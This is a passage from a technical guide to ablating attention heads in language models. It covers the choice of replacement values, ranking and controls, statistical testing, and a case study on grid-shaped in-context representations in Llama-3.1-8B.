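$$a^{*}=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;\,r\to a)\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the intact model's, and is zero when they are identical. A random replacement can't do less harm on average than *a*\*, because every constant it could draw does at least as much harm as *a*\*. There is no formula for *a*\*, so the researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

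They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They argue that most of the harm measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

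Li and Janson also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical prompt, in this case one with different names. This changes little besides the information of interest, but it requires well-matched prompts, which are hard to construct for most tasks. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

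This argument is strong if the goal is to measure how much a component matters for predictions, though Li and Janson concede that a trained constant might activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. The argument is weaker for convergence, because the constant is optimal for preserving predictions, which are often only weakly related to similarity. Training the constant to preserve the similarity score instead would be worse, because it would favour whatever value best hides the effect of the removal. Each head or set of heads also needs its own training run. Mean ablation is a reasonable substitute, because Li and Janson show that the mean would be the best constant if the rest of the network were linear and harm were measured as squared distance.

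### When zero and mean ablation disagree

Replacing a head's output with zeros or with its mean often gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the variation between random samples of problems. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used mean ablation on 12 models and report that their findings hold under other ablation methods.

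*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) ablated the 1% of residual-stream dimensions that responded most to a given grammatical rule. Across seven models, setting these dimensions to zero lowered accuracy on that rule by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random dimensions. Setting them to their means also lowered accuracy more than doing the same to random dimensions. Zero and mean ablation differ only in whether they keep the mean, μ, so their results can differ more where μ is large.

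A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows how badly zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the residual stream down into thousands of features that are each active on few inputs. One feature in layer 12 responded to repeated words. Setting head 3 of that layer to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing head 6 cut it by only 12%, so head 3 seemed to drive the feature. But replacing head 3 with its mean raised the activity by 7%, and under mean ablation no head in the layer appeared to drive the feature.

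Head 3 may add a constant amount to the feature regardless of the input, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. Alternatively, head 3 may signal that the text contains a repetition. The mean μ was computed on the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition, so μ would include this signal and mean ablation would leave it in place. Computing the mean on text without repetitions would help separate the two explanations. This result comes from one layer of one model, so it does not show how common such disagreements between the methods are. Removing head 6 reduced another feature in the same layer by about 30% under both methods, which is much better evidence that a head drives a feature.

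The reference inputs matter just as much in tests of convergence. To test whether a head makes the representations of translations more alike, researchers should average its output over sentences with many meanings and in all the languages. Averaging separately for each meaning would keep the information that the ablation should remove, and doing so for each language would keep the difference between languages.

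### Why CKA cannot tell constants apart at first

For tests of convergence, the disagreement between zero and mean ablation has a useful limit. Let $b_i$ be everything in the residual stream just after the attention block for input *i*, except the removed head's contribution. Zero ablation leaves $b_i$. Mean ablation leaves $b_i + c$, where $c = W_O^{h}\mu$ is the same vector for every input. CKA first subtracts the average over inputs, which gives

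$$(b_i+c)-(\bar b+c)=b_i-\bar b$$

The constant cancels, so CKA at this point is identical under both methods and under optimal ablation. Debiased CKA, and RSA and neighbour overlap based on ordinary distances, also give the same result under all three methods, because adding the same vector to every point does not change the distances between them.

Plain cosine similarity immediately differs between zero and mean ablation. Suppose $b_i$ is (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another, and *c* is (2, 2). Under zero ablation the cosine is 0. Under mean ablation the vectors are (3, 2) and (2, 3), and their cosine is 12/13, or 0.92. A head with a large average output can therefore appear to produce most of the raw similarity under zero ablation and none of it under mean ablation.

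CKA can also differ once the stream has passed through a non-linear step, such as normalisation or a feed-forward block. For example, a unit might output the first number minus 1 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. After zero ablation, it would output 0 for both of the inputs above, so it would not distinguish them. After mean ablation, it would output 2 and 1. Olsson and colleagues describe the same risk in real models, where removing a head can shift the inputs of a feed-forward block enough to "break" some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role.

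It is therefore worth measuring CKA at two points, first between the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks and then further on. If zero and mean ablation give different scores at the first point, and none of the exceptions below applies, the code probably contains a mistake. If the scores agree there but differ later, the difference comes from how later layers respond to the constant, and a claim about the head should not depend on it.

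The cancellation holds only if the replacement is the same for all the inputs compared and nothing non-linear comes between the projection and the read-out point. The replacement varies between inputs if researchers use a different mean for each token position and read out sentences of different lengths at their last token. Gemma 2 models, for example, break the other condition because they normalise the attention block's output before adding it to the stream, so the two methods can already differ at that point.

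Resampling behaves differently because it inserts new variation. Suppose each input's representation is a single number, the sum of a part *b* from the rest of the network and a part *d* from the head. The two parts are unrelated and vary equally. With single numbers, CKA is the squared correlation, so its value can be calculated for two simple cases:

| The other model represents | Intact | Constant replacement | Resampling |
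|---|---|---|---|
| only *b* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| only *d* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the head contributes nothing to the similarity, but replacing its output with a constant doubles the score because that output was diluting what the two models share. Resampling keeps the same amount of unrelated variation, so the score doesn't change. In the second row, the head supplies all of the similarity, and both methods show this. Mean ablation, with resampling as a check, is therefore a good default for studying convergence. If the score rises under mean ablation but not under resampling, the head was probably adding unrelated variation.

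Resampling needs repeated draws, because a single draw can be unusual. Each input also needs its own randomly chosen replacement. If a sentence and its translation both receive the head's output on the same third sentence, that shared output artificially raises their raw similarity.

### Freezing the attention patterns

Changing a head's output may change which positions later heads attend to, and Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. In a full ablation, they overwrite the head's output and let everything after it change in response. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record every head's attention weights, then run it again with the head's output overwritten and all heads forced to use the recorded weights. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, although the information at those positions may have changed.

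Full and pattern-preserving ablation can give opposite results for a previous-token head. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", fully ablating the previous-token head stops the induction head from attending to "sat". Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head still attends to "sat" because it uses the recorded attention weights, so the previous-token head would look unimportant for copying even though copying depends on it.

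Pattern-preserving ablation therefore doesn't fully remove the head, since the recorded attention weights still carry information from it. Its advantage is simplicity, because fixed weights make each head's action linear. In a model without feed-forward blocks, the ablation amounts to subtracting every term that involves the head from the model's output. This is not exact in a model with feed-forward blocks.

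The choice between full and pattern-preserving ablation does not always matter. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, removed single heads from small models to see how this changed how well the models' predictions matched human reading times, and both methods gave similar results. In a test of convergence, full ablation should come first, because the question is what the network does without the head. Pattern-preserving ablation is a useful follow-up. If similarity falls only under full ablation, the head probably matters because it guides where later heads attend. If similarity falls under both, the head also contributes through what it writes to the residual stream.

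### Removing a head at one position or at all of them

Most studies overwrite a head at every token position, which is the right way to test whether the model needs the head at all. Overwriting it only at the last token tests only whether the head brings information to that token directly, because the head still works at all earlier positions and later heads can carry its results from there to the last token. If similarity at the last token persists when the head is overwritten only there, but not when it is overwritten everywhere, the information probably reached the last token indirectly, through earlier positions.

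The first position deserves an exception. Li and Janson start every prompt with the same padding token and never overwrite it. Since nothing comes before this token, a head's output there is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the input. Heads may also attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant, so changing it could disrupt them for no benefit.

The mean can be computed separately for each position or pooled over positions. Li and Janson compute one mean per position, which suits prompts that follow a template, although it keeps whatever is typical of each place in the template. *Deneb-Vritra* uses a single mean over all token positions of 80 items. Position-specific means can fail in longer texts, because if only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value and the ablation removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by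 pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Researchers can also block a single route between two positions. *Deneb-Vritra* does this by setting the attention scores for chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity in every head across several layers. The attention weights must still sum to one, so the remaining ones grow. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The head still runs but reads more from the other positions, so the result reflects both the lost connection and the extra reading.

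### Heads that share keys and values

In the original transformer, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine how strongly a head attends to each position, and values are the information it takes from that position. Many newer models save memory by sharing keys and values among several heads, a design called grouped-query attention. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set.

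Each head still has its own queries, attention weights and slice of the input to the output projection, so it can be ablated separately. In Llama-3.1-8B each slice is 128 numbers long, so, counting from zero, head 5 occupies positions 640 to 767. Overwriting these numbers removes only head 5. Overwriting the values that head 5 uses would also remove heads 4, 6 and 7, which share them.

The four heads in a group read the same values, so one may replace another if they attend to similar positions. If removing one head leaves similarity unchanged, it is worth removing the whole group before concluding that what the head computes is unnecessary.

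## How to choose the components to remove and the controls to compare them with

Llama-3.1-8B has about nine trillion possible sets of five heads, too many to test. Researchers instead score every head, remove the highest-scoring ones and compare the result with what happens when they remove other heads. A poor choice of score, data or comparison can produce a convincing result even when there is no real effect.

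### Four ways to rank heads

The ranking method that takes the least compute uses attention patterns. Researchers run the intact model and record how much attention each head pays to certain positions, such as the token an induction head should attend to. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that such a ranking can depend heavily on which tokens the attention is measured from. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, by attention to the part of an image that a question was about. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96–99 of their top 100 heads. But measuring attention from different tokens, such as the whole question instead of only the last token, typically kept only 49 of those heads in the top 100.

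A head's attention to something also does not show that the model uses it. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked attention to the image in the 100 heads that attended to images most, the model answered questions about images as well as before. Blocking it in 100 heads they had found by measuring attention from the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.11.

A second option is to measure similarity in each head's own output. Pinier and colleagues measured how similar each head's outputs were across 1,200 items, then correlated these similarities with a table of which items followed the same abstract pattern. This measure is the closest to a claim about convergence, but the heads it finds may only carry similarity they received from earlier layers. A head may also write so little to the residual stream that its output hardly affects similarity there.

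A more direct method is patching, in which researchers replace one head's output with its output on another input and measure how the result changes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used patching to distinguish heads sensitive to content from heads sensitive to abstract structure. For the prompt "The painting is North of Ali", they inserted each head's output on "The mountain is North of Ali" to measure the effect of content, and on "The painting is South of Ali" to measure the effect of structure. For convergence, the simplest equivalent is to remove each head in turn and record how much the similarity score *S* drops.

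That takes one run over the data per head. A gradient estimate, also known as attribution patching, is much faster. Let *M*(*a*) be the outcome as a function of a head's output *a*, and δ the change that the intervention makes to that output, which is −*a* for zero ablation. Then

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all heads. The estimate is exact only if the outcome changes in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the largest part of the error is ½ δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* contains the second derivatives, and that it comes mainly from how later layers respond. *AtP* (2024) describes one such case: attention that is already almost entirely on one token barely reacts to a small change, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect it.

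The estimate's accuracy varies between models. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and true effects, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, so the estimate was good at finding the most important heads but unreliable for ordering the rest. In one of the robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), estimated and true effects were essentially uncorrelated (*r* = 0.089). Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with the estimate, then correcting the estimates that are likely to have large errors. Actually removing the top few dozen heads is a simpler check.

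Gradient estimates work for cosine similarity and CKA, but not for neighbour overlap or RSA with rank correlation. A tiny change in the representations usually doesn't alter the order of the distances, so the gradients of the latter two measures are zero almost everywhere.

Ranking heads by the damage their removal causes tends to favour heads that every task depends on. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, therefore ranked heads by selectivity, the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. A study of convergence could similarly take the drop in similarity for pairs that should converge and subtract the drop for pairs that should not.

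### Ranking and testing on different data

Suppose none of a model's 144 heads affects similarity, and their measured effects are only independent random noise. The five largest effects would average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. The average of five random heads has a standard deviation of 0.45 on the same scale, so the top five would appear to beat random sets by almost five of those standard deviations. On new inputs, their average effect would be about zero.

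Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call ranking and testing heads on the same data circular analysis, or "double dipping". The solution is to rank the heads on a discovery set and test them on a held-out set. For example, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, ranked heads by patching effect on 256 samples and then tested the removal of the top-ranked heads on 500 other samples.

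The data has to be split by item rather than by pair. If an English sentence is in the discovery set, its translations and paraphrases have to be there too, and pairs with one sentence from each set have to be discarded. Settings such as the layer, the number of neighbours *k* and the number of heads to remove should also be chosen using only the discovery set.

### Removing growing sets

A ranking does not determine how many heads to remove, and the measured effect can depend heavily on the number. In Kadir and Sonntag's experiment, removing heads according to one ranking had an effect of 0.126 with 100 heads, 0.092 with 140 and 0.145 with 160. It is therefore better to remove progressively larger sets and plot the effect against the number of heads removed.

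For each ranking, Pinier and colleagues removed the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 heads of Llama-3.1-70B, then continued in growing steps until they had removed all 5,120. The last step also checks the code, because all rankings must give the same result once no heads are left. Removing the top 125 heads by patching effect was enough to lower accuracy from 71.5% to below the chance level of 25%.

With many set sizes to choose from, researchers can easily pick the one that looks best. To prevent this, they can fix the size using the discovery set or test the average gap between the tested and control curves. Pinier and colleagues averaged this gap over the first 30% of heads.

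### Three controls

| Control | What it holds equal | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Number of heads | Removing any heads in that number has the same effect | Differences in depth and damage |
| Layer-matched | Number of heads in each layer | Removing any heads from those layers has the same effect | Differences in damage |
| Damage-matched | Loss of performance | Any equally harmful removal has the same effect | Differences in number and depth, unless researchers match these too |

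Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment shows why comparing with random heads may not be enough. They measured the correlation between a model's answers and human accuracy. In Gemma-4-12B, removing the heads most sensitive to content lowered this correlation much more than removing random heads did, and removing the heads most sensitive to structure lowered it less. But the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than the structure-sensitive ones, and the random heads came from anywhere else in the model. Early heads affect every later layer, so depth may explain part of the difference. Comparing each set with random heads from the same layers would show how much.

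To build a layer-matched control, researchers count the tested heads in each layer and draw the same number from the other heads in that layer. This becomes difficult with large sets. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps in a model's reasoning matter, removed up to 512 heads, including most of the heads in some late layers. If a tested set contains 60% of a layer's heads, at least a third of the control's heads in that layer must also be in the tested set. This overlap understates how much the tested set differs from other heads.

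A damage-matched control takes more work. Researchers first measure the damage from removing the tested set, meaning how much it lowers the log-probability of correct answers. They then adjust the size of the random sets until removing them does the same damage on average, as Pinier and colleagues did by bisection, and compare how much similarity drops in each case. The match is rarely exact, so they should report the damage from both the tested and random sets. Plotting similarity against damage for random sets of many sizes is more informative. If the tested set lies on that curve, removing it lowers similarity no more than its general damage would predict.

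This is the most important of the three controls for convergence, because a badly damaged model can lose every kind of similarity. The other two are still necessary, since removing a few early heads can do as much damage as removing many late ones, but in quite different ways. Researchers can also match the property they used for ranking. Kadir and Sonntag compared the heads they had found from the question with random heads that had similar amounts of attention to images, and the heads found from the question still mattered more.

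### An audit of GPT-2 small

Huang tested several of these precautions on GPT-2 small. In the main task, which tested copying, the model was given four random words followed by the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang made 200 examples and used half for ranking and half for testing. Huang also used 200 simple addition problems to check whether the heads mattered specifically for copying.

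The audit first examined the misplaced ablation, which was applied after the output projection instead of before it. Across the 144 heads, its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the two sets of five heads with the largest effects did not overlap.

Accuracy turned out to be a poor outcome for both tasks. GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions right, so no removal could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, which leaves room for large drops but hides cases where the model becomes less confident and still gives the correct answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −7.44 nats for addition and −0.83 for copying. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm.)

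Huang removed each head separately and selected the five with the largest effects on the discovery half. On the held-out half, removing one of them increased the loss by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. The average increase was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five and 0.051 for 1,000 layer-matched sets, and no control set reached 0.412 (*p* = 0.001 for both comparisons). The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so selection noise had little influence in this case.

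The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them affected copying more than addition by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random sets, but 7.8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large (*p* = 0.078). In the single larger run Huang had committed to, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274), though removing the heads still affected copying more than either control did.

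Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between misplaced and correct cut | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Top-five heads in common | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on copying / addition | 99.5% / 0% | 90.0% / 0% |
| Selected heads, held-out effect (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random sets | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.054 |
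| Copying effect minus addition effect | 0.139 (*p* = 0.078) | 0.492 (*p* = 0.001) |

The heads did pass the specificity test in DistilGPT2, but addition is a weak comparison task for both models because neither can do it. A second task that both models perform well would show more clearly whether the heads matter for tasks in general.

Huang also notes that the audit was limited to zero ablation, one way of splitting the data and two closely related models. The audit removed heads one at a time, so its results do not show what happens when all five are missing. Huang does not claim that the heads carry out the copying, and three of GPT-2's five cannot be induction heads, because they are in the first layer.

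Showing that a component is necessary does not show what information it carries, as an example from Quirke illustrates. One head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B was important for calculating with clock times, but it apparently carried general context rather than the operation to perform. Inserting its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but the rise was even larger, 1.338 nats, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation.

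### Floors and ceilings in similarity scores

Similarity scores can saturate, just as accuracy can. The share of comparisons in which a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one can stay at 100% even if a removal greatly narrows the gap between their scores, so researchers should also report the matched-pair contrast Δ. Raw cosine similarity can also be close to its maximum of 1 unless researchers centre the representations first.

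If two models have a neighbour overlap of 0.02 and the chance level is 0.01, losing all convergence would lower the score by only 0.01, which noise could easily hide. Before ranking any heads, it is worth checking that the intact models' score is well above chance and well below the maximum, and choosing other inputs or another read-out point if it is not.

This problem can affect just one of the two parts of a contrast. To cancel general damage, Kadir and Sonntag subtracted the damage on mismatched images, which did not show the correct answer. But the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.217 on these images, already about chance with four options. General damage could hardly lower it further, so there was little to subtract. They also added questions that the model could answer from text alone, and blocking the selected heads from seeing the image left those answers intact.

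The matched-pair contrast has the same weakness. If matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.6 and non-matching pairs 0, damage that halves every similarity lowers Δ from 0.6 to 0.3. The non-matching average stays at 0, so the drop looks like a specific loss of convergence even though the damage is general. Damage-matched controls would reveal the problem, because their Δ would fall by about as much.

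### From control draws to a p-value

Let *m* be the number of control sets, and *b* the number of them that lower similarity at least as much as the tested set. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the tested set is no different from a random one, its effect is equally likely to take any rank among the *m* + 1 effects. The probability that at most *b* controls have an effect at least as large is therefore (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). In Huang's audit, *b* was 0 and *m* was 1,000, which gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This holds only if the effects are measured on held-out data, because a set chosen for its large effect on the same data differs from a random one even if no head matters.

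Using *b*/*m* instead is a common mistake. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that this formula can give a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. If researchers tested each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B against 1,000 draws, they would expect about one p-value of zero even if no head had any effect.

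With *n* random draws, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). Jiang et al. and Studdiford and Lupyan each used five random sets, so their minimum was 1/6, or 0.17. Twenty draws allow 0.048, but this is not enough for several tests at once. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so they increased the draws to 250 for their two strongest sets. The corrected value was 12/251, or 0.048. Layer matching can also limit the number of distinct controls. A single head in a layer of 12 has only 11 possible replacements, so *p* cannot fall below 1/12.

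A single random control set is nearly useless when results vary widely between random sets. Kadir and Sonntag also forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how much this moved the model's answer towards that part. They found that scores for individual layer-matched random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, but the two earlier studies they examined had each used only one random set.

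Huang's 1,000 draws needed no extra runs because they only averaged single-head effects Huang had already measured. But when researchers remove several heads together, each control set needs its own run. A few hundred draws are a reasonable target if the model is small enough.

The p-value must also come from directly comparing the tested set with the controls. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against concluding that two effects differ just because one is significant and the other is not.

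### Pairs that share an item

Control draws show whether a set of heads is unusual, but not whether the result would hold for other inputs. Checking that requires a confidence interval over inputs, which is easy to get wrong with similarity data because the pairs are not independent. A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs, but each sentence appears in 99 of them, so one odd sentence affects 99 similarities. Pinier and colleagues mention this as a limit of their brain comparison, which had 28 pairs formed from only eight patterns.

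The error can be large. Suppose the similarity of two items is the sum of one number for each, $s_{ij}=a_i+a_j$, and these numbers vary independently with variance σ². Each pair then has variance 2σ², so treating the 4,950 pairs as independent gives their average a variance of 2σ²/4,950. But the average over all pairs is twice the average of the 100 numbers, so its true variance is 4σ²/100, which is 99 times larger. A confidence interval that assumes independent pairs would be about ten times too narrow. Real similarities also vary in ways specific to each pair, which makes the error smaller, but rarely small enough to ignore.

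Researchers can fix this by treating the item as the unit of analysis and resampling whole items together with all their pairs. They need to ensure that an item drawn twice does not count as its own match. For translations, an item is one meaning with all the sentences that express it. Adding languages or paraphrases increases the number of pairs but not the number of items, so it does not replace testing more meanings.

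## A case where removing heads destroys the shared structure: word grids learned in context

In the experiment with words on an invisible grid, convergence takes place within one text, where the vectors of neighbouring words on the grid become more alike than those of words further apart. Researchers agree that the grid appears in the vectors, but disagree about what produces it and whether the model uses it. Removing attention heads has helped answer the first question more than the second.

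### The grid and the original explanation

In *ICLR*, Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a four-by-four grid of 16 words, where each step went to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. They averaged each word's residual-stream vectors over the last 50 tokens. They plotted the 16 averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. After long walks, the averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid, somewhat squeezed at the edges.

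They also scored the pattern with Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar vectors. In its normalised form it is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector of word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. On this grid, 24 of the 120 pairs of words are neighbours, so vectors unrelated to the grid would have an energy of about 0.2.

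Accuracy here means the total probability the model gives to valid next words. Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then relies on it, and they described this as an "emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well". But the order of the two events is weak evidence that one causes the other, since both could depend on having seen enough text.

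Park and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. On a grid of 25 words, a given word has roughly a 1 − (24/25)¹⁰⁰, or 98%, chance of appearing within 100 tokens, so a perfect copier would be accurate almost immediately. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out a copier that needs only one or two examples, but real induction heads are less reliable and may need many more.

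### Removing the two kinds of head

Arditi (2026) revived the copying explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference. Every step in a random walk leads to a neighbour, so an induction head that repeats an earlier step always makes a valid prediction. The model can therefore do the task without a map of the grid.

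To find the relevant heads, Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on repeated sequences of 32 random tokens, once by average attention to the preceding token and once by prefix matching, as Olsson and colleagues had done. These sequences were unrelated to the grid, so the ranking and the test used different data.

Arditi then set the outputs of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads on each list to zero and ran the model on 16 walks of 1,400 tokens, one from each starting word. For comparison, Arditi removed four random sets of 32 heads, drawn from outside the top 32 of both lists. The plots used each word's average vector at layer 26 over the last 200 tokens.

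| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | No plot |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | No plot |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | No plot |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Broken up |

Removing the induction heads made the model's predictions much worse but left the grid in place, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads broke up the grid. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because removing the same number of induction heads reduced accuracy nearly as much without breaking up the grid. A closer comparison would be between the plots without the top four induction heads and without the top two previous-token heads, where accuracy was similar and still well above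 chance.

Accuracy fell in both cases partly for the same reason, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight or nine previous-token heads almost eliminated induction in three other models. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy was still about twice the chance level and kept rising as the text grew longer, though lower-ranked induction heads may account for this. The ablation therefore does not establish Arditi's claim in the conference abstract that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance.

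### How mixing neighbours produces the pattern

Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads mixing each word with the neighbour before it. A word's vector, averaged over many occurrences, therefore contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours.

A path of four words, *a*–*b*–*c*–*d*, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the words start with unit vectors $e_a$, $e_b$, $e_c$ and $e_d$ at right angles to each other, so that every pair has a cosine of 0. Adding to each word the average of its neighbours gives

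$$\begin{aligned}
m_a&=e_a+e_b\\
m_b&=e_b+\tfrac12(e_a+e_c)\\
m_c&=e_c+\tfrac12(e_b+e_d)\\
m_d&=e_d+e_c
\end{aligned}$$

The vectors for *a* and *b* now have an inner product of 1 + ½ = 1.5 and lengths of √2 and √1.5, so their cosine is 1.5/√3, or 0.87. The vectors for *a* and *c* have only half of $e_b$ in common, which gives 0.5/√3, or 0.29. The vectors for *a* and *d* still have no components in common.

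| Cosine with *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Similarity now falls with distance along the path, although the calculation used no distance greater than one. The normalised energy drops from 0.5, its chance level for this path, to 2/11 (about 0.18). Undoing the mixing would return all the cosines to 0. If this explanation is right, the ablation should do the same to the grid.

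Arditi also found signs of mixing in individual vectors. The vector for "math" tended to lie between the average positions of "plane" and "math" when it followed "plane", and between those of "egg" and "math" when it followed "egg". This is good evidence that the model mixes neighbours in this way, because it comes from the intact model.

### What the ablation leaves uncertain

Arditi judged the grid by eye from two-dimensional plots, which can miss a structure that lies outside the two directions that vary most. Park and colleagues had already seen this when they arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The usual weekly order filled the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Similarly, removing the previous-token heads might have moved the grid to other directions. Removing the induction heads might also have weakened the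 grid considerably while leaving it recognisable.

The normalised energy would help settle both questions because it uses all directions. Researchers could compute it for every set size, estimate a chance level by shuffling the words' positions, and see whether it rises more after removing previous-token heads than after removing induction heads. They could also compute it for the random sets, which Arditi used only for accuracy. Layer-matched sets would matter most, because previous-token heads come before the induction heads they feed, so removing them can disrupt the representations in more layers.

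Arditi used only zero ablation. PCA subtracts the mean, as CKA does, so removing a head's average output cannot affect the plot immediately after the attention block, but it could affect the plot by layer 26. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation, using a mean over all the words on the grid, would test whether it does.

Mixing also doesn't explain why the grid appears late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, and any 200 tokens contain each word about 12 times on average, which should be enough to average over at most four neighbours. Arditi acknowledges this problem and suggests that the theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) might explain it.

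In this theory, heads attend to earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours throughout the text, and the mixing repeats across layers. Yang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the vectors for a word approach a common value as the text gets longer, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* at position *k*. Patterns that change gradually from neighbour to neighbour become more prominent in later layers, much like in the second round of mixing in the table. The theory takes the attention patterns as given, but the four types of attention it allows account for over 70% of the attention connections that Yang and colleagues found in practice.

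If this is right, induction heads should help build the grid too, because the words they attend to are also neighbours of the current word. Yet the grid was still there after the top 32 induction heads were removed. Either previous-token heads and the remaining induction heads were enough to build it, or the grid became weaker in a way the plot did not show.

### Removing the grid and keeping the heads

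Removing previous-token heads takes away both the grid and the information that induction heads need, so the resulting drop in accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the grid. A better test is to change the grid directly and leave the heads in place.

In a small experiment of this kind, Park and colleagues took the vector of the last word in a walk and changed its first two principal components to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, or 68% when they changed three components. The rate was 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. They describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

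In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), a reply to Arditi, Ransome instead deleted the directions that contain the grid. To find these directions, Ransome combined the two main directions from each of ten walks over the same grid and kept the three dimensions that captured most of their variation. Deleting these three dimensions from the residual stream lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random dimensions gave 89.7%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how previous-token heads help the model, not merely a byproduct.

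Both experiments are strong evidence that these directions affect predictions, but they do not show that the model uses them as a map. In the path example, every mixed vector is a sum of the words' own vectors, so the directions that separate the two ends of the path also help to identify the words. Moving a vector along them makes it resemble a different word, and an induction head could then copy what followed that word. Deleting them makes the words harder to tell apart, which would hurt copying too.

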